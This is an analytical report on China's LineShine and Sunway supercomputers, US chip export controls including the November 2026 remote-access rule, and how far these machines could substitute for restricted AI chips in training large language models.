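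The latest major change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, the new rule does four main things:

- It requires a licence for AI chips that will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 2,400 A100s, and networked sites can count as one.
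- It requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.
- It leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had already stopped enforcing.

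The first of these changes affects companies that rent foreign chips more than it affects supercomputing centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese users from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

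The change for foundries matters more for machines like LineShine, because it makes foreign production of an advanced Chinese processor even less likely.

### What the rules can reach when the design is Chinese

Chinese state media present LineShine as proof that the restrictions have failed. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls it "a fully domestic system" and credits sanctions with pushing Chinese engineers to develop a new design. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) notes that LineShine is about 21% faster than El Capitan on the benchmark.

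The commentary is right that Shenzhen still built the fastest machine on the TOP500 after the listings took away the centres' access to American processors. NUDT also replaced the Intel coprocessors in Tianhe-2 with its own after 2015. But "fully domestic" can refer only to a machine's design and assembly, and not to the equipment used to make its chips. Neither article gives evidence that the chip factory used only Chinese equipment, and a TOP500 rank cannot show this.

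The 2022 rules can require a US licence even for a delivery inside China, for example when a Chinese factory makes a processor with American equipment and delivers it to the Shenzhen centre. The United States has no practical way to stop such a delivery, but it can stop foreign suppliers from helping the factory.

Suppliers need a US licence to provide any item covered by US export law that will be used to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory with an advanced production line. A logic chip line counts as advanced if it works at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or makes the three-dimensional transistors used at those sizes. A supplier that does not know how advanced the factory is still needs a licence for equipment and materials made specifically for the chip industry. The rule also covers spare parts, so it can reduce the output of existing lines. The most important lithography machines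 come from the Dutch company ASML, so the controls also depend on the Dutch government.

The Bureau also restricts parts that Chinese companies need to build their own chip-making equipment. This is meant to slow the development of replacements for American tools.

Engineers use specialised software, mostly from American companies, to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a modern chip. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the software will be used to design an advanced chip for production in China. Existing copies are harder to control, because a design team that already has the software can keep using it without updates. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers to stop all sales to China, but it withdrew the order about six weeks later.

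Chinese memory companies are developing their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the rules on factory equipment apply to advanced memory as well as processors. A processor like the LX2 could run with less HBM, or with none, as the SW26010-Pro does, but it would then often have to wait for data.

The rule on advanced factories excludes assembly, testing and packaging as long as these steps don't make the chip itself more advanced. This helps Chinese manufacturers because the LX2 combines several dies and HBM in one package. The separate restrictions on HBM and listed companies still apply.

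The controls may also weaken as alternatives appear. The Bureau can review an application case by case if a foreign product outside American control does the same job. A Chinese factory that can buy from a good local supplier does not need a licence.

### Who made the SW26010-Pro

The Next Platform's report that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the chip with a 14-nanometre process is plausible, but the evidence is not conclusive.

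The chip's performance fits this account. Compared with TaihuLight's processor, it has 1.5 times as many cores, vector units twice as wide and a clock speed about 1.55 times as high (2.25 GHz instead of 1.45 GHz). Together these changes would multiply performance by about 4.7, close to the actual 4.6. Making all of them on one chip usually requires a better manufacturing process, and 14 nanometres would be a plausible step up.

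The timing is also consistent with SMIC having made the chips, since it started producing 14-nanometre chips in quantity in 2019 and scientists were using the full machine by 2021. However, neither the performance nor the timing rules out a foreign manufacturer, because foreign foundries could also make 14- or 16-nanometre chips at that time and the Bureau did not list the Sunway chip designers until April 2021.

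The October 2022 restrictions on advanced chip factories came too late to prevent the new Sunway machine, because its chips already existed. The restrictions could still make replacement chips and a successor harder to produce.

### Who made the LX2

Less is known about the LX2. Dongarra's report is the most detailed public description of LineShine, but he writes that the chip's exact model, manufacturing process and manufacturer "are not stated".

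Morgan names Huawei as the Shenzhen centre's design partner, which is plausible because Huawei's Kunpeng processors use the same instruction set family, Arm, as the machine's chip. Ling's *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine*, published in the South China Morning Post in May 2026, is tagged "Huawei Kunpeng", but a keyword does not show who designed the chip. Phytium also designs Arm processors and has long worked with the supercomputing community around NUDT. Huawei is the most likely partner, but this is an inference.

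LineShine's energy use gives a clue to the manufacturing process. These figures come from the HPL speeds and power use in Dongarra's comparison:

| Machine | HPL speed | Power | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93 petaflops | 15.3 MW | 6 |
| Fugaku | 415 petaflops | 28.3 MW | 15 |
| Frontier | 1,353 petaflops | 29 MW | 47 |
| LineShine | 2,198 petaflops | 42 MW | 52 |

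The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Frontier's GPUs on a 6-nanometre process. A 14-nanometre chip would be unlikely to match them, so the LX2 probably uses a process of roughly the 7-nanometre class or better. But design also has a large effect. Fugaku's processor is made on a 7-nanometre process but has no matrix units, and the machine does less than a third as much work per watt as LineShine.

If the chip is in this class and a Chinese factory made it, SMIC is the most likely maker, because it is the only Chinese foundry known to have made such chips in large numbers. The main alternative is a foreign foundry that did not know who the real customer was. This has happened before. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, even though TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. There is no comparable evidence for the LX2.

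The size of the order is not enough to answer the question. LineShine has 45,360 processors with two compute dies each, or about 91,000 dies. If each die measures 800 square millimetres, about 64 fit on a standard wafer. The machine would need about 2,800 wafers if half the dies worked, or 7,100 if only a fifth did. A large foundry processes that many in days or weeks, but SMIC has much less capacity on its advanced lines and could use the same wafers for AI chips.

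The source of the HBM is just as uncertain. LineShine has about as much HBM as 18,000 H800s, a small enough amount to have come from stocks bought before the December 2024 restrictions.

The LX2's memory is unusually fast for its capacity, which might point to a Chinese supplier. The chip reads its HBM at 125 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte of capacity, compared with 39 for the A100. An HBM stack's speed depends mostly on its connections, while its capacity depends on the number and size of its memory layers. The LX2 may therefore use stacks with few layers, which are easier to make. A new manufacturer might start with such stacks, but the LX2's designers could also have chosen them to save money or space.

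Laboratories can identify the process used to make a chip by cutting the chip open and measuring its transistors. Analysts have studied Huawei's phone and AI processors this way, but no laboratory has published such an analysis of the LX2.

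## How far these machines could replace restricted AI chips

At the best speeds measured so far, the new Sunway machine and LineShine could each do the arithmetic for training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about a month. The largest American training runs would take them decades. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has trained a leading language model on either machine. Companies that cannot buy enough NVIDIA chips in China have found much larger sources of computing power elsewhere.

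### Ninety days on each machine

The last column of this table shows how much arithmetic each machine would do in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) if one developer had exclusive use of it and it always ran at its best measured training speed.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Best training speed (exaflops) | Share of peak | Power | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 0.125 (FP64) | 0.02 (estimate) | 19% | 15 MW | 2 × 10^23 |
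| New Sunway machine | 5.3 | 1.18 | 22% | no official figure | 9 × 10^24 |
| LineShine | 9.8 (nodes used) | 1.54 | 15.7% | 42 MW | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 1.05 (in FP32) | 35.5% of FP32 peak | no official figure | 8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 GPUs | 2.0 | 0.79 | 38.9% | about 2.6 MW (estimate) | 6 × 10^24 |

The TaihuLight row assumes that the whole machine would be as efficient as one of its processors was on an image classifier. LineShine's power of 42.2 megawatts (Tech Wire Asia, 2026) is for the whole machine running a benchmark. The estimate for DeepSeek's cluster assumes about 10 kilowatts for each server of eight GPUs.

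LineShine did only twice as much useful arithmetic as DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs, and the new Sunway machine did at most 1.5 times as much. CNIS could probably do much better than the figure in its row, because its only published training run used FP32. At 20% of its 16-bit peak, it would do 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

In principle, LineShine could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a dense model with about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens. This estimate assumes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. The same compute could instead train a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, on 54 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as DeepSeek used.

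The total would be lower in practice because the speed tests were too short to include many failures and restarts. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) assumes that a large cluster of Chinese accelerators makes progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. That would reduce LineShine's 90-day total to between 4.8 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

LineShine's measured efficiency may not carry over to language models, because its best result is for a small dense model that needed no all-to-all exchanges. If a large MoE model reached only 5% of the machine's peak, 90 days of training would still provide 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 required. At the 2% that the satellite-image team got from the vendor's matrix library, training DeepSeek-V3 would take more than six months.

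A single user also rarely gets an entire shared national machine for 90 days. A developer might instead get a tenth of LineShine for a year, which would provide about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the measured efficiency. The smaller allocation would suit training better in one respect, because 2,000 nodes can work with much smaller batches than 20,000 can.

Cunningham estimates that a model's final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing in a development programme, since the team also has to test designs and data on smaller models and refine the finished one. Five times DeepSeek-V3's final run would be 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP, or about four months of LineShine's entire capacity.

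### Comparison with recent training runs

The next table shows how long the two machines would need for some recent models, again at their best measured speeds and without interruptions.

| Training run | FLOP | New Sunway machine | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 32 days | 25 days |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 98 days | 75 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 235 days | 180 days |
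| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 13 years | 10 years |

Cunningham estimated the figures for Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and for Kimi K3, from the Chinese AI company Moonshot. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained Kimi K3 on, so he assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

American companies have not published the training compute of their leading 2026 models. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used for the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If training compute kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would each need around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take LineShine about 40 years.

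A model's quality depends on more than compute. Cunningham notes that Western commentators describe Moonshot's Kimi K3 as frontier-class, although he estimates that training it took only about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. This suggests that developers with Moonshot's data and expertise could train a strong model on a machine that can do a few times 10^25 FLOP.

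However, K3's design would be difficult for either machine. Its router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, so data would have to cross the network many times in every MoE layer. Neither machine has a published result for a language model of this kind. The half-year estimate for LineShine is therefore closer to a lower limit than a forecast.

### How many H100s is LineShine worth?

Analysts often express the size of an AI cluster in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs with the same combined peak performance. An H100 does 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so LineShine's 10.9 exaflops are equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. The new Sunway machine is equivalent to about 5,400.

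The result depends on the number format. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is also Epoch AI's method. Zhang and colleagues give the LX2's 8-bit peak as 960 trillion integer operations per second, which makes LineShine worth twice as many H100s as in 16-bit arithmetic. Measures based on memory or FP64 also give more than 11,000:

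| Measure | One H100 | LineShine | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 989 teraflops | 10.9 exaflops | 11,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 80 GB | 1.45 petabytes | 18,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 trillion per second | 43.5 × 10^18 per second | 22,000 |
| FP64 arithmetic | 67 teraflops | 2.7 exaflops | 41,000 |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | 181 petabytes per second | 54,000 |

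The 16-bit figure is the most relevant one for training. The 8-bit figure overstates the machine's capability because it applies only to integers. A science centre would still want the machine because matching its FP64 performance in simulations would take 41,000 H100s.

All of these numbers compare peaks. At 15.7% utilisation, LineShine's best run did as much useful arithmetic as 3,900 H100s would at 40%.

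### The size of dedicated AI sites

Dedicated AI data centres are much larger. The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated its size from company statements and satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) put the site at roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

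| Site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| LineShine | 11,000 (22,000 in 8-bit arithmetic) |
| Sugon 8000, with 100,000 cards | 47,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 130,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |

The first two rows use 16-bit peaks, and the others use Epoch AI's 8-bit estimates. The difference matters little for NVIDIA's chips because their peaks, like the H100's, double from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2's 16-bit peak is therefore about 100 times LineShine's.

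Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and that its computers use 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 3.8 for LineShine in 16-bit arithmetic. The site's Ascend chips, also a Chinese design, therefore provide more AI computing per watt than LineShine does.

Horinger had the computing power of only 41,000 H100s in May 2026, but this doubled by August, when another building came into use. Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. American sites are growing too. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it doubles about five times in three years, which is how long LineShine took to develop and build, so it is hard for a supercomputer built on that schedule to keep up.

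### Does LineShine defeat the export controls?

Shenzhen officials present LineShine as proof that China no longer depends on foreign technology. Peddie's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* quotes Li Xiaoli, deputy director of the city's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau, as saying it demonstrates "complete self-reliance and controllability across the entire stack". The national centre in Shenzhen lists training large AI models among the machine's intended uses.

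Peddie, an analyst of the graphics chip industry, agrees that LineShine is a serious problem for US policy, which he thinks was not designed to stop such a system. The October 2022 supercomputer rule does cover LineShine, but it is weak against a machine whose chips, network and storage come from China. Peddie also points out that GPU systems still train AI models faster for the same power.

Experts interviewed by Reuters in June 2026 were more sceptical. Jimmy Goodrich said that China was "hoping to convince the world export controls are useless" and that people would ignore the details. LineShine has no advanced AI chips, probably because the tools for making them remain under US controls, according to Reuters. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, was less surprised by the machine's speed than by China's decision to submit it to the TOP500 and seek recognition.

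Goodrich and Li are partly talking about different things, since a country can be self-reliant in supercomputers and still lack the chips to train the largest AI models. LineShine supports Li's claim for simulation, although who made the chips, and with what equipment, remains an open question. The published speeds support Goodrich's position on AI.

LineShine could plausibly serve as a reserve if the United States cut off every other source of computing power. Chinese officials could set it aside for a few months to train one model for state use, which would not require matching the largest American data centres. Its processors have worked together on one training job in full-machine runs, and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for a mid-sized model. However, the longest published training run on LineShine lasted about three hours. The government could also turn to the Sugon 8000 or Huawei's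 clusters, which have more 16-bit capacity.

Supporters can also argue that efficiency will improve. Zhang and colleagues made their program ten times as fast on a single node. They also list a trillion-parameter language model that reached 31.9% of peak on 2,048 AMD GPUs, the type used in the American supercomputer Frontier. At that efficiency, LineShine would sustain 3.1 exaflops and could do the arithmetic for training one Kimi K3 in 90 days. That would be a large improvement but still far short of the biggest training runs.

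Engineers would first have to adapt their software to these machines. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate that moving a project to Huawei's Ascend chips can add at least 50% to its time and cost. Ascend already has a framework, libraries and many users, so moving to LineShine would probably take more time and money, and moving to a Sunway machine would probably take even more. Later users would have less work to do if the first team shares its code. AI programming tools should reduce the work further, though less for Sunway.

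### Energy

Training DeepSeek-V3 on LineShine would take about 25 gigawatt-hours at the measured speed. DeepSeek's GPU cluster used around 3.4 gigawatt-hours over 54 days, based on the estimated power draw of 2.6 megawatts. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 million on LineShine and $270,000 on DeepSeek's cluster.

An extra $1.7 million is little for a government to pay for a model it could not otherwise train. China is also building power plants quickly, which could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*). High energy use is therefore a weak objection to one LineShine, but a stronger one to a hundred, which would need 4.2 gigawatts in places with suitable grid connections.

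### What else the chips could have been

China's capacity to make advanced chips and their memory is limited, so making processors for supercomputers may mean making fewer AI accelerators. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as NVIDIA. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot meet demand in China.

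How much AI computing LineShine displaced depends on which component is scarcest. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two compute dies like the LX2, has a 16-bit peak of about 750 teraflops and 128 GB of HBM:

- If the limit is the number of compute dies, LineShine's 91,000 dies could have gone into 45,000 Ascend chips, assuming dies of the same size and quality. Those chips would have a combined peak of 34 exaflops, three times LineShine's.
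- If the limit is HBM, LineShine's 1.45 petabytes would have been enough for only 11,000 Ascend chips, with a combined peak of 8.5 exaflops. That is less than LineShine's own peak.

Recent estimates suggest that HBM is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. The LX2 uses little HBM because it keeps most of its data in ordinary memory. China may therefore have given up little or no peak 16-bit performance by building LineShine.

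The objection is somewhat stronger after accounting for utilisation. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation for large training runs on Ascend chips, based on a result reported by Huawei. At that rate, the 11,000 Ascend chips would sustain about 2.6 exaflops, compared with 1.7 for all of LineShine at 15.7%. Future LineShines would also compete more directly with Ascend chips for compute dies if Chinese HBM becomes plentiful.

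LineShine also gives Chinese scientists an FP64 machine for weather, materials and engineering research, which Ascend chips could not provide. Even in the worst case, the AI capacity given up for it equals about 23,000 H100s, a little over a quarter of Horinger's.

### Scientific models and serving finished ones

The machines make more sense for scientific AI than for large language models. According to a table by Zhou and colleagues, other teams trained their universal models of atoms on at most 512 H100s. That many H100s have under 5% of LineShine's 16-bit peak performance, so even a small share of the machine would be a large resource for most research groups. Some of this work also needs FP32, which suits the LX2 better than 16-bit training does.

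Serving finished models might also suit LineShine's hardware. To write each token, a computer has to read all the active weights, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. A dense model with 20 billion parameters takes up 20 GB in an 8-bit format. An LX2 can read that from HBM in 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 for an H100, so the LX2 could in theory write up to 200 tokens per second for one user.

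Each LX2 has only 32 GB of fast memory (HBM), divided among eight clusters of cores. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 21 processors to hold its weights in that memory, and they would have to exchange data for every token. No published test shows how fast LineShine serves such a model. A national centre would also have to set aside nodes permanently for a chatbot, because its users cannot wait for other jobs, such as weather simulations, to finish.

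Serving models on Chinese hardware also matters for export controls, because it frees a company's scarce NVIDIA chips for training. Cunningham gives an example from a leaked investor meeting, where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 recent NVIDIA GPUs. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's current users and handle much of the later stages of its training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek did the main training of its V4 model on them.

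### What Chinese developers use in 2026

Chinese developers still prefer NVIDIA chips for their most important training runs. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now make up over half of the Chinese market. In June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that companies widely use these chips to run models, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

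More direct evidence comes from the models themselves. Before training starts, software fills the weights with random numbers, and the pattern depends partly on how many processor blocks the GPU has. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* searched for combinations of hardware and starting values that reproduce these traces:

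| Developer | Model | Chip identified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026) | NVIDIA Blackwell |
| MiniMax | M3 (June 2026) | NVIDIA Blackwell |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | NVIDIA Blackwell |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | NVIDIA Blackwell |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | newest models the method could read | NVIDIA Hopper |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | no trace of NVIDIA |

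Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H800. Companies need a US licence to export its successor, Blackwell, to China. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. It identifies the chip that created the starting weights, so a developer could in principle have trained the model on a different chip. It also cannot show where the chips were, and a Chinese company may have rented them abroad.

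The same analysis estimates that the Blackwell runs each used roughly 500 to 3,000 GPUs for two to three months. The best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs, whereas LineShine would need 40,960 processors for half a year. A company that can get a few thousand Blackwell GPUs therefore has little reason to adapt its software to a national supercomputer.

Developers who cannot get restricted AI chips have tried other NVIDIA products first. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other companies have trained models on large numbers of linked desktop chips. These chips lack the fast links of data-centre GPUs, but they run the same software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will keep choosing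 Western chips when they can get them and pay the extra cost of Chinese ones when they cannot.

LongCat-2.0 is the main exception. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, which Cunningham considers technically feasible. He infers that the chips were probably of the Ascend 910B class, because Meituan said each had less memory than an H800. He estimates that the run took about 33 days, which would mean an average of 3.5 exaflops including interruptions, more than twice LineShine's best speed. LongCat performs below the leading models, which is consistent with Shen's statement about China's top models.

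Meituan's choice is especially informative because the company was willing to do without NVIDIA but still chose accelerator cards over a supercomputer. The PanGu-α and TeleChat teams also chose accelerator cards, and the GLM-130B team chose NVIDIA GPUs after getting its code to run on a Sunway machine. Researchers have had access to the Sunway machine since 2021, so the lack of a major commercial model trained on it after five years is fairly strong evidence that developers do not consider it worth the effort. The evidence is weaker for LineShine, which is new. Companies may also have wanted time on these machines but been unable to get it.

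Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that they had remote access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November 2026 US rule on remote access may reduce these numbers. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh describes the rule as part of a wider effort that also targets smuggled chips and the use of American models to train Chinese ones. He expects Huawei to become more important as a result.

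Chinese supercomputers would also matter less if the United States sold China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls on NVIDIA's H200, because three million of these chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so three million would equal about 270 LineShines. If Chinese companies instead lost all the foreign computing power they rented in 2026, LineShine could replace about 1% of it.
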